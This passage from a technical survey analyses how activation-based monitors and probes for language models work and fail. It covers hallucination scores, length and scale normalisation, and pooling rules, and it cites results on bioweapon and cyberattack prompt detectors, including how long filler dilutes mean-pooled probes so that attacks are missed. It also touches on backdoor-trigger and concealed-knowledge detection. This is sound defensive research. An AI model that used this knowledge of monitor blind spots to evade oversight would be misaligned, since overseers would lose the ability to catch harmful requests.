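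| Statistic | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral | Mean AUROC, Llama | Mean AUROC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −0.185 | 0.311 | 0.520 | 0.544 |
| Effective rank | 0.763 | 0.803 | 0.638 | 0.611 |
| EigenScore | 0.826 | 0.894 | 0.686 | 0.656 |

Effective rank, a close relative of matrix entropy, rises strongly with answer length, while the log-determinant does not. On both Llama and Mistral, the statistics that correlate more strongly with answer length also detect wrong answers better. Three statistics are too few to establish a rule, but length alone does about as well as effective rank. When the prompt included five example answers, effective rank reached 0.678 on Llama and 0.697 on Mistral, and answer length in tokens reached 0.671 and 0.693.

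### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, introduced EigenScore to measure whether a model gives consistent answers. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness. Each answer contributes one vector, the hidden state of its last token in the middle layer. The score is

ln det(Σ + αI) / K,

where K is the number of answers, Σ is a matrix of dot products between their vectors (after subtracting from each vector its own average value), and αI adds a constant α = 0.001 to every eigenvalue. If the answers agree, their vectors are similar and most eigenvalues are close to zero. A high score means that the answers differ, which suggests that the model is guessing.

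The constant α prevents the collapse that affects an ordinary log-determinant. In the four-token example, adding 0.001 gives a score of −0.89 whether the smallest eigenvalue is one millionth or one trillionth. The builder's choice of α therefore determines how small a direction's eigenvalue must be before its exact size has almost no effect on the score.

Chen and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.765 to 0.827 for EigenScore with LLaMA-7B on four question-answering datasets. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, EigenScore classified 76.7% to 81.3% of answers correctly, depending on the number of sample prompts. But when Aiersilan tested EigenScore on three models and four datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.433 to 0.529, with the lowest value for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA.

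In Aiersilan's test, monitors are used to judge ready-made answers, which explains most of this failure. EigenScore uses only the answers that the model generates from the question, so the true and the false ready-made answer to a question get roughly the same score, and the expected AUROC is about 0.5. A linear probe that used the ready-made answers reached 0.914 on the same data. With about 200 answers of each kind, the standard error is roughly 0.03, so EigenScore's 0.433 is low but gives little reason to think that it ranks true and false answers in reverse. Aiersilan also attributes the failure to the protocol and expects sampling methods to do better when they are used to judge a model's own answers.

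The two studies also computed the score differently. Aiersilan used the last layer, where Chen and colleagues had found much weaker results than in the middle layer. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false answers, uses the last layer by default and averages the hidden states over all the tokens of an answer. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, that combination also did worse than the last token in the middle layer. A poor result for "EigenScore" may therefore reflect the choice of layer or token.

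*The Illusion of Progress* provides a fairer test because it applies EigenScore to questions that the model answered itself. The result depends heavily on how the answers are graded. On Mistral, EigenScore's mean AUROC was 0.817 when correctness meant sharing enough words with a reference answer, and 0.656 when a language model judged the meaning. The word-overlap rule tends to mark long answers as wrong, which favours any statistic that rises with length. Chen and colleagues used a similar rule for some of their results.

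With five example answers in the prompt and a language model as judge, EigenScore reached 0.747 on Llama and 0.694 on Mistral. It outperformed the length of a single answer by 0.076 on Llama and 0.001 on Mistral, but required generating ten extra answers to every question.

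## Normalising for length, scale and subject

On Mistral, EigenScore barely outperformed answer length, so anyone building a monitor needs ways to remove the effect of length from its score. The scale of the hidden states and the subject of the text can also change the score when the event of interest has not changed. Normalisation reduces these influences, but it also discards information, some of which may be useful.

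### Attention entropy and the number of visible tokens

In Ostmeier and colleagues' tests, the text averaged 26 tokens for trivia questions and 1,242 for questions with several passages. A head that spreads its attention evenly has a Shannon entropy of ln 26 = 3.26 at the first length and ln 1,242 = 7.12 at the second, while its Gini–Simpson index rises only from 0.962 to 0.9992. This small rise is a practical advantage of HeadEntropy, but it is still more than ten times the average drop of 0.0035 that accompanied learning an answer.

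Li and colleagues define three alternatives to raw Shannon entropy. One divides the entropy by ln N, its maximum for N visible tokens. Top-k entropy keeps only the k largest weights and rescales them to sum to one. Fixed-window entropy keeps and rescales the weights of the first K visible tokens, whatever their size. The table applies these to three hypothetical heads, with k and K both set to 20. Each cell gives the value for 26 visible tokens and then for 1,242.

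| Statistic | Even over all tokens | Even over the latest eight tokens | Half on the first token, the rest even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw entropy | 3.26 → 7.12 | 2.08 → 2.08 | 2.30 → 4.25 |
| Entropy divided by ln N | 1 → 1 | 0.64 → 0.29 | 0.71 → 0.60 |
| Top-20 entropy | 3.00 → 3.00 | 2.08 → 2.08 | 1.96 → 0.12 |
| Entropy of the first 20 tokens | 3.00 → 3.00 | 0.69 → undefined | 1.96 → 0.12 |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.962 → 0.999 | 0.875 → 0.875 | 0.740 → 0.750 |

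Dividing by ln N removes the length effect entirely for the first head, but it creates one for the second, because that head attends to eight tokens however long the text is.

Top-20 entropy overcorrects badly on the third head, which has an attention sink. As the text grows, the head's remaining weight spreads over more tokens, so the first token comes to hold almost all the weight in the top 20. The fixed window can also miss everything a head attends to. In a real model, softmax would leave tiny weights inside the window, and rescaling them would give an entropy that describes almost none of the head's attention.

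The best correction therefore depends on whether a head's attention widens as the text grows, which a builder can measure on ordinary texts of different lengths. The choice of correction can also change a study's conclusions. Li and colleagues found that low-entropy tokens drew on fewer positions than high-entropy tokens under every version of the measure they tried. Low-entropy tokens attended to more distant text under the normalised version, but the raw version reversed this result.

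Averaging attention distributions before computing the entropy inflates the result, as *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) points out. If two heads each put all their weight on a different token, each has an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of 0.69. Li and colleagues average over heads first, so their entropy partly measures how much the heads differ.

### Adding or averaging over steps

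A monitor that computes an entropy at every step of an answer can add the values or average them. There is a theoretical reason to add entropies of next-token probabilities, which are outputs and not internal states. By the chain rule for Shannon entropy, the entropy of the distribution over whole answers is the sum of the expected entropies of the steps. For example, a model that chooses between two equally likely words and then between two more can write four equally likely answers, so the total entropy is ln 4, which equals ln 2 + ln 2.

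If each step has two equally likely options, ten steps allow 1,024 equally likely answers. The mean entropy per step is ln 2 whether there is one step or ten, so dividing total entropy by length removes the difference between one uncertain step and ten.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, measured the resulting loss. Four models attempted 500 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, developing 32 candidate answers to each problem in parallel. At each step, the researchers averaged the next-token entropy over the candidates. The table shows how well the sum and the mean of these values over steps predicted whether the final answer was right.

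| Benchmark | Model | AUROC, sum | AUROC, mean | AUROC, answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.825 | 0.714 | 0.690 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.821 | 0.699 | 0.678 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.824 | 0.531 | 0.722 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.866 | 0.390 | 0.852 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.760 | 0.728 | 0.592 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.779 | 0.820 | 0.479 |
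| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.686 | 0.697 | 0.493 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.733 | 0.691 | 0.626 |

On MATH500, dividing the sum by length lowered performance by between 0.11 and 0.48, and for Llama the mean predicted correctness in the wrong direction. On GSM8K, where length is a poor predictor of correctness, the mean did slightly better than the sum for two of the models.

For Llama on MATH500, length alone does nearly as well as the sum, so the sum might be little more than a measure of length. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested this with a related entropy of order 4. They sorted the answers into four groups by length and split each group at its median entropy. In every group, the high-entropy half was less accurate, by 18 to 39 percentage points on MATH500 and 13 to 29 on GSM8K. Lengths still vary within each group, but length alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

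The order also affects how closely the sum tracks length. At order 0, each step contributes the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so the sum is the length multiplied by a constant. At order 1/4, the rank correlation between the sum and the length was at least 0.93. Order 1/2 gave the best results on MATH500 for all four models, with AUROCs of 0.834 to 0.884.

The argument for adding entropies across tokens relies on the chain rule, which does not apply to attention entropies because a head's weights at successive tokens are not the probabilities of successive choices. Their sum would mostly reflect the number of tokens, so HeadEntropy's mean is the safer choice.

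### Subtracting the trend with length

Averaging can also reverse a length effect instead of removing it. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found that an uncertainty score based on the probability of Llama's whole output rose with output length, while two scores that average over tokens fell.

Their remedy is to fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length, and then subtract the prediction:

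corrected score = score − (a × length + b).

Suppose the line predicts 2.0 for an answer of 50 tokens and 5.0 for one of 200. If their actual scores are 2.4 and 5.1, the corrected scores are 0.4 and 0.1, so the short answer now counts as more uncertain.

In translation, quality hardly depended on length, so subtracting the length trend discarded little useful information. But in GSM8K, longer solutions were more often wrong, and a good score should reflect that. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and add that trend back to the score. Fitting the second line requires graded examples. The score and the quality measure also need comparable units, or one trend will outweigh the other.

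A trained probe can pick up length without receiving a token count. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that responses under 1,000 tokens and over 8,000 tokens activate different groups of features in a model's hidden states, most clearly in the middle and late layers. One precaution is to match lengths in the training data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a probe meant to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. The test prompts had a median length of 248 characters and the ordinary ones 113, so the researchers sorted the test prompts into 30 bins by length and drew equally many ordinary prompts for each bin. Matching removes only the differences that the builder thinks of, and this probe still responded to format. It tended to classify ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten to look like benchmark questions.

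### Features of very different sizes

Some dimensions of a hidden state have much larger values than others. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), values reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values, one or two directions can account for more than half of the variance at the affected layers.

These huge values carry little information about the text. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they stay in the same dimensions, at the same size, whatever the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the affected token's entire hidden state is nearly identical across inputs. Yet these huge values can dominate any dot product or distance that includes them.

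Standardising puts all dimensions on the same scale. For each dimension, it replaces the value x with

(x − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are that dimension's mean and standard deviation in the training data. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows how much this can matter. The method looks for answers that a model knows but conceals, using the direction from the average hidden state of wrong options to that of correct ones. On Gemma-3, standardising raised its recognition score from 0.389 to 0.735.

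*Grounding Probes* (2026) shows that a linear probe on standardised values is equivalent to one on the raw values with different weights, so standardising does not widen the range of rules the probe can represent. It does change which rule training finds, because regularisation penalises large weights. Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 100 and another has a standard deviation of 1. For a change of one standard deviation in either to move the score by 1, their weights must be 0.01 and 1. If the penalty is the squared weight, it is 10,000 times as large for the second dimension. After standardising, the penalties are equal.

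The drawback is that a dimension that barely varies gets as much influence as any other, even if its variation is noise. μ and σ may also be wrong for texts unlike the training data.

### Vectors of very different lengths

Whole vectors can also differ in length, and dividing a vector by its length leaves only its direction. In the earlier example, one very long hidden state reduced the effective number of directions among 101 perpendicular vectors to 1.1. Scaling all of them to unit length restores the number to 101.

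The most extensive evidence comes from image classifiers. A common way to spot unfamiliar images uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector x lies from the centre of a class, relative to how much the training data vary in each direction:

d = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here μ is the average vector of the class, and Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, d is the sum of the squared standardised values. The detector flags an image that is far from every class.

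*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that vector lengths in many models vary much more than this method assumes. In one such model, short vectors had small distances whether or not the image was familiar. This explains why the detector often missed plain black images, which tend to produce short vectors.

Müller and Hein then scaled every vector to unit length before estimating the averages and the covariance. They tested 44 models, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. Scaling reduced the average share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%. It made results worse for three models, two of which had a training recipe that already produced vectors of consistent length.

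*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides a smaller example, a search for hidden triggers in language models that compares activations on 518 groups of prompts. In one model, the trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts about Harry Potter stood out by 6.16 standard deviations when the comparison used only the angle between vectors, and by 3.24 when it also used length.

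Vector length can be informative, though. Müller and Hein cite earlier work in which unfamiliar images produced shorter vectors, but show that this does not always hold. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), a detector of false statements, uses vector length as one of its features. A builder who is unsure whether length matters can scale the vectors and keep the length as a separate feature.

A dimension with much larger values than the rest still dominates a vector's direction after the vector is scaled to unit length. For example, (8000, 3, 4) and (8000, −3, −4) have a cosine similarity of 0.999999, but without the first dimension they point in opposite directions. It is therefore better to standardise or remove such dimensions before scaling.

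### Comparing an answer with altered versions of itself

The effect of subject matter is harder to remove because there is no single number to divide by. Yeats and colleagues propose correcting for the differences between subjects in the five-fault experiment with perturbation normalisation, which compares each answer with slightly altered versions of itself.

The procedure starts by locating the answer in the text, here a number. It then creates six altered versions by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number, and has the model read each one. If f is the statistic for the original, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the statistic over the altered versions, the normalised score is

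(f − μ)/σ.

Suppose a correct product scores 2.1, while its altered versions average 2.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A correct date scores 3.1, while its altered versions average 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both normalised scores are −2. A wrong product that scores 2.3, the same as the average of its altered versions, has a normalised score of 0. The wrong product looks safer than the correct date on the raw scale because its score is lower, but its normalised score is correctly higher.

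Yeats and colleagues tested this on the mildest errors, with all three subjects mixed. The AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.96 for the log-determinant, by about as much for matrix entropy, and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score.

These gains probably come from more than removing the subject. Without normalisation, the best result on the same errors within a single subject was 0.88 for multiplication, 0.66 for history and 0.58 for counting, all below 0.96. The altered versions add information about how the model processes competing answers. The test may also have suited the method, because when a wrong answer is off by 1, 2 or 5, one of the six alterations produces the correct answer, which makes the wrong one easier to detect.

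The method needs a clear answer and a sensible way to alter it. Yeats and colleagues suggest that another language model could locate the answer in real conversations. Changing a number is easy, but it is much less clear how to alter a legal argument slightly. The model also has to process six more texts, which removes much of the advantage of monitors that need little computation.

Perturbation normalisation also cancels whatever the versions have in common. This helps control for length, since changing a number rarely adds many tokens. But if an answer is irrelevant to the question, all its altered versions are too, so the log-determinant would probably lose much of its ability to detect irrelevant answers.

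### Describing a text by its distance from anchors

Another approach compares every text with a fixed set of examples, called anchors. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) uses this approach to transfer a probe from one model to another. An ordinary probe cannot be transferred this way because hidden states in different models may have different numbers of dimensions, and even dimensions with the same index need not correspond.

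Bakker and Louizos join a text's hidden states from all layers into one long vector u and do the same for each anchor, giving a vector v. They then compute the angle between the two:

angle = arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|)).

With 300 anchors, each text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. Rotating all the vectors together or changing their lengths doesn't change the angles, so a probe trained on one model's angles can run on another's. The new model only has to process the anchors once, without labels.

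On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC. In a safety test, probes predicted whether another model would label a response as unsafe. On the BeaverTails prompts, AUROC was 0.949 when the probes were trained and tested on the same model and 0.864 after transfer. On the Toxic-chat prompts, it fell from 0.875 to 0.836.

Transfer worked less well on TruthfulQA, where the probes had to pick the correct answer from two. The AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725, although ordinary probes trained on each model's own hidden states averaged 0.894. The new models contained the information, but its relation to the anchors was different. These figures do not measure whether an alarm threshold chosen on one model would work on another.

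### A check on harmless cases

Before correcting for length and subject, a builder can check whether they affect the score, using a few hundred harmless cases that cover the lengths and subjects expected in use. The builder computes the rank correlation between the score and the number of tokens, and compares the differences between subject averages with the spread within each subject. Using only harmless cases is important because, if harmful prompts tend to be longer, even a perfect monitor's score will correlate with length in data that includes both kinds.

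Even when the correlation between score and length is near zero, short texts may cause most of the false alarms, because an average over few tokens varies more than an average over many. An overall false-alarm rate of 5% could be 9% on the shorter half of the texts and 1% on the longer half. Counting false alarms separately for each length range and subject will reveal this.

The labels need the same check, as the word-overlap grading of EigenScore showed. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight uncertainty methods in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* and found the same problem. Answer length was competitive when correctness was judged by similarity to a reference answer, but came last when a language model judged it. Random labelling errors do less harm, because they pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method.

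The builder of a trained probe can also train a control probe that can succeed only by using the suspected influence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by learning position alone. The researchers trained control probes on labels predictable only from each position's success rate. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 on Llama and 0.263 on Qwen.

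## Pooling token scores into one score

A probe that has learned a direction w gives each token i a score, sᵢ = w · xᵢ, where xᵢ is the token's hidden state after any normalisation. Builders use at least seven pooling rules to combine the scores of all the tokens in a text into one. The rules often perform similarly on short texts, but on prompts of nearly a million tokens, Google DeepMind's probes missed between 0% and 99% of attacks, depending largely on the pooling rule.

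### Seven pooling rules

The table defines the rules and applies each one to a text of five tokens with scores of 0, 4, 2, 0 and −1. The weights aᵢ add up to one.

| Rule | Pooled score | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n | 1.0 |
| Last token | sₙ | −1.0 |
| Maximum | largest sᵢ | 4.0 |
| Softmax | a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, with aᵢ proportional to exp(sᵢ/φ) | 1.7 for φ = 5, 3.6 for φ = 1 |
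| Attention | a₁(v · x₁) + … + aₙ(v · xₙ), with aᵢ proportional to exp(u · xᵢ) | 2.5 if the second token has 60% of the weight and the others 10% each |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | largest Eᵢ, where Eᵢ = αsᵢ + (1 − α)Eᵢ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 | 2.0 for α = 0.5 |
| Rolling mean | largest average of T neighbouring scores | 3.0 for T = 2 |

Softmax pooling gives high-scoring tokens more weight, and the temperature φ sets how much more. Attention pooling uses two learned vectors, u to compute each token's weight and v to compute its score, so a token's weight need not match its score. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" had a high score, but "research" and "purposes" got most of the weight, and the probe classified the text as low-stakes.

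With α = 0.5, the EMA gives the newest token a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. The squares of these weights sum to 1/3, so the effective number of tokens at order 2 is 3. Taking the largest EMA is therefore much closer to taking the maximum than to averaging the whole text.

The maximum gives a different result if the builder pools the hidden states before scoring them, because the usual method then takes the largest value in each dimension. If two tokens have hidden states (3, 0) and (0, 3) and w is (1, 1), each token scores 3. The pooled vector is (3, 3), which scores 6 but resembles neither hidden state. Two papers that report "max pooling" may therefore have tested different rules.

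Every rule in the table can run while a text is arriving. For attention pooling, Kramár and colleagues show that the monitor needs to store only the current weighted average and the running total of exp(u · xᵢ). Each new token adds its term to the total, and the average then moves towards the token's score by a fraction of the gap between them equal to that term's share of the new total.

### From the mean to the maximum

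The power means behind the Hill numbers run from the average to the maximum, but they require positive values, and token scores can be negative. Taking the power mean of exp(sᵢ) and then its logarithm solves this:

L_β = (1/β) ln((exp(βs₁) + … + exp(βsₙ))/n).

As β approaches 0, the power mean approaches the geometric mean of the exponentials. The logarithm of that geometric mean is the ordinary mean of the scores, so L_β approaches the ordinary mean. As β grows, the largest score dominates the sum, and L_β approaches the maximum. For the five scores in the table, L_β approaches 1.0 as β approaches 0, is 2.6 at β = 1 and 3.7 at β = 5, and approaches 4.0 as β grows.

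Softmax pooling ranges from the mean at high temperatures to the maximum at low ones, as McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues note in a summary of their study. Whether a temperature φ is high depends on the spread of the scores, because doubling every score changes the weights exactly as much as halving φ does. If a long text's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, softmax pooling exceeds the mean by about σ²/φ. McKenzie and colleagues used φ = 5. At that temperature, the pooled score is about 0.2 above the mean when the standard deviation is 1, so it is nearly the mean. When the standard deviation is 10, the pooled score is about 20 above the mean, or two standard deviations.

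The rolling mean also ranges from the maximum, when the window is one token wide, to the mean, when it spans all n tokens. Unlike softmax pooling, it depends on the order of the tokens, so it favours high scores that occur close together.

### A short burst and a faint shift

Suppose the token scores of harmless texts vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of n scores then has a standard deviation of 1/√n. If an attack raises k of the scores by δ, the mean rises by kδ/n, which is

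kδ/√n

standard deviations. An attack that raises twenty tokens by 4 stands out by 2.5 standard deviations in a text of 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.25 in a text of 100,000.

A rolling mean of width 20 still finds the attack in the longer text if the twenty tokens are adjacent. The window that covers them averages about 4, while the highest of the nearly 100,000 harmless windows usually averages about 0.9.

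In the opposite case, the score rises by 0.1 on every one of 1,000 tokens. This raises the mean by 0.1 × √1,000 = 3.2 of its standard deviations. The maximum also rises by 0.1, but its standard deviation across harmless texts is about 0.35, so the rise is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

The next table shows the share of attacks each rule catches when the builder sets a separate threshold for each rule and length to give a 1% false-alarm rate.

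| Attack | Mean | Maximum | Rolling mean, width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 adjacent tokens up by 4, among 1,000 | 58% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20 adjacent tokens up by 4, among 100,000 | 2% | 91% | over 99% |
| All of 1,000 tokens up by 0.1 | 80% | 2% | about 5% |

Lowering the temperature φ in softmax pooling makes the burst easier to detect but the faint shift harder to detect. At φ = 5, the burst among 100,000 tokens stands out by about 0.5 standard deviations and the faint shift by about 3.0, close to the mean's 0.25 and 3.2. At φ = 1, the figures are about 5.9 and 1.4.

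A rolling mean can still detect the burst when its window is half or twice the burst's length. The twenty tokens stand out by 17.9 standard deviations in a window of 20 tokens, and by 12.6 in a window of 10 or 40.

Real token scores are not independent. If a text's subject shifts all its scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging over more tokens cannot remove that variation, so the faint shift never stands out by more than one standard deviation, however long the text is. Detecting a faint shift with the mean therefore requires correcting for subject first, while a burst of 4 is large enough to detect despite this variation.

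### False alarms and lost signals

The maximum produces more false alarms on longer texts because each extra token is another chance to cross the threshold. If a harmless token crosses it with probability p, a harmless text of n tokens sets off an alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the example, a threshold of 4.26 gives a false-alarm rate of 1% on texts of 1,000 tokens, 9.6% on texts of 10,000 tokens, and 63% on texts of 100,000 tokens. Raising the threshold to 5.20 brings the rate at 100,000 tokens down to 1%, and the monitor still catches 91% of the bursts.

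The mean fails differently, by missing bursts in long texts. With the threshold of 0.074 set for texts of 1,000 tokens, the monitor almost never sounds an alarm on texts of 100,000 tokens, because a burst raises their mean by only 0.0008. Lowering the threshold to 0.0074 brings the false-alarm rate back up to 1%, but the monitor then catches only 2% of the bursts.

A high error rate on long texts can therefore come from a bad threshold, as it did for the maximum, or from a lost signal, as it did for the mean. A builder can correct the threshold without changing the probe, but no threshold can recover a lost signal. An AUROC calculated only on long texts distinguishes the two causes. For texts of 100,000 tokens, it is about 0.99 for the maximum and 0.57 for the mean.

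### Anthropic's cheap monitors

Cunningham and colleagues encountered this dilution when they built monitors for prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They trained a linear probe on the average hidden state of each of about 70,000 synthetic prompts. They then compared averaging over all tokens, as in training, with taking the largest EMA (α = 0.5).

Cunningham and colleagues compared averaging and an exponential moving average (EMA) with separate classifiers of several sizes. Averaging did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses 0.6% as much computation as the main model. The EMA did better than a classifier using 2% and worse than one using 9%. They explain that dangerous content may take up a tiny part of a long prompt, so noise from the rest can obscure it when scores are averaged. Both versions used the same trained probe, so the gain came from the pooling rule.

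Cunningham and colleagues also tried a version of last-token pooling. They appended a question asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, and read the hidden state at the end of that question. The question should lead the model to gather the relevant information in one place, and this method performed about as well as the EMA. It takes more computation because the main model has to process the added question. They put the extra computation at 3%, against an illustrative 0.1% for the EMA.

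Before computing the EMA, they squeeze each token's score into the range from 0 to 1, which limits how much one token can raise the average. If the surrounding tokens score zero, a single token can raise the EMA to at most 0.5, and crossing a threshold of 0.9 takes at least four high-scoring tokens in a row. Without this step, one extreme token can trigger the alarm by itself.

### Gemini and prompts of a million tokens

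Kramár and colleagues tested pooling on a much larger shift in length. Their probes use Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long. To make long test prompts, they added whole code repositories to ordinary coding questions and to harmful requests. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful requests came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

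The researchers chose each threshold on short prompts by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic. The last weight is large because attacks are rare in practice. The researchers also repeated the comparison with a weight of 1 for missed attacks, which favours higher thresholds.

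Their attention probe passes each hidden state through a small neural network, then adds up the results of ten attention heads, each with its own u and v. "Read by maximum" in the table means that each head contributes its highest token score instead of a weighted average. The rolling probe takes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest one.

| Probe | Long attacks missed (weight 5) | Long false alarms (weight 5) | Long attacks missed (weight 1) | Long false alarms (weight 1) |
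|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Linear, EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% | 4.76% | 4.19% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 92.21% | 0.0% |
| Attention, read by maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.16% | 3.82% |
| Trained and read by maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% | 3.90% | 3.33% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 9.96% | 0.37% |

The same probes have much closer miss rates on short attacks. With the main weights, the linear probe with mean pooling missed 13.69% of these attacks, the attention probe 9.98%, the attention probe read by maximum 8.35%, and the selected rolling probe 8.58%. A builder who tested only short prompts would have had little warning of the larger differences on longer ones.

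The linear mean and the EMA again share a training method, so the probe had learned a direction that separates attacks from harmless text. Averaging over the whole prompt then hid the difference. Training probably weakened both linear probes somewhat, but that cannot explain a rise in missed attacks from 14% to 99%. On other datasets, Kramár and colleagues found that their linear probe did much worse than ordinary logistic regression, which they attribute to settings tuned for larger probes.

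Attention pooling should in principle ignore the filler, since it can learn a low weight for it. But softmax gives every token some weight, and the weights of a million filler tokens add up. Suppose u · x is 5 higher for each of twenty harmful tokens than for any filler token, so that each counts exp(5) = 148 times as much. Among 1,000 filler tokens, the harmful ones have 75% of the total weight. Among 900,000, they have 0.3%. Keeping 75% would require a gap of 11.8 instead of 5, and training on short prompts gives the probe little reason to learn one that large. (The paper describes attention as prone to false alarms on long inputs, but its figures show missed attacks.)

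Changing the error weights helps to distinguish bad thresholds from lost signals. For attention read by maximum, the change cut false alarms from 43.97% to 3.82%, while missing 2.16% of attacks. Most of those false alarms therefore came from a threshold that was too low for long prompts. The comparison is imperfect because the new weights may also have selected a different training run. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error under the same weights.

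The attention probe and the linear mean missed most attacks, and raising their thresholds could not help them catch more. In the main results, the attention probe caught 12% of the long attacks with no false alarms on 812 harmless prompts. Some attacks therefore scored above all the harmless prompts, and a lower threshold would probably catch more. The linear mean caught 0.87% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, so at that threshold an attack was hardly more likely than a harmless prompt to set off the alarm. The signal appears to be lost, but confirming this would require an AUROC for long prompts, which the paper does not report.

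The maximum performed worse with more attention heads. With twenty heads, the probe trained and evaluated with the maximum had a false-alarm rate of 82.14% on long prompts. One likely reason is that each head's maximum rises with prompt length. For standard normal scores, the expected maximum is about 3.2 among 1,000 tokens and 4.8 among 900,000. Over that increase in length, a sum of ten such maxima rises by about 16, and a sum of twenty by about 32. Doubling the heads to twenty did not harm the rolling probe in this way, and its false-alarm rate was 1.0%.

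Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling probe with ten heads for further experiments. The percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, so the probe missed about seven of them, and it raised ten false alarms on the 812 harmless prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a monitor, missed 6.06% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless prompts. Small differences between the best probes mean little at this sample size. The paper's overall errors are harder to interpret than the separate miss and false alarm rates, because they match those rates only if missed attacks are weighted by 2 rather than the stated 5.

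An automated search produced a similar design. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 probe architectures, starting from attention pooling. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and the system keeps the best versions. Both programs they examined use maxima over tokens, and the final one combines the highest value of each feature with the lowest. It missed 4.76% of long attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.72%. The search scored candidates partly on long prompts, so its success on them is less surprising.

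Training on long prompts also works. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks, with 1.17% false alarms, but its training cost 22 times as much. The hidden states of million-token prompts do not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the system must keep moving them in and out. This cost arises once per probe, so it may be acceptable for a final version but not for a search over thousands of designs. If the threshold is the only problem, a developer can instead set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, which requires long harmless prompts but no retraining.

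Attention can still perform well when there is no shift in length. Kramár and colleagues also compared the probes on public datasets without such a shift, using Gemma-2 9B. Attention was at or near the top, and reading the attention probe by maximum lowered the median AUROC by about 0.005.

### When the evidence runs through the whole text

McKenzie and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking for high-stakes conversations. Attention, softmax and the mean did best and performed similarly. The maximum, the last token and a rolling mean of width 40 did worse.

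McKenzie and colleagues used texts of at most 4,000 tokens, so dilution was a much smaller problem than in the Gemini tests. They were also detecting a different kind of event, high-stakes conversations. They argue that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, because context can change what a single word implies. Even their attention probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and changed its classification when they removed "emergency". The maximum is more sensitive to such words because low scores elsewhere in the text can't reduce it.

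On one dataset of medical dialogues, the maximum and the rolling mean nearly matched the leading rules. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes in those dialogues may depend on specific words. They also saw dilution on a small scale. The attention probe's score fell when they put a request for ways to harass people after a request for a Barcelona travel plan.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found the same pattern on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on the same kind of synthetic high-stakes prompts and tested them on real conversations. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.774 with mean pooling and 0.755 with attention, compared with about 0.69 for two probes that read only the last token.

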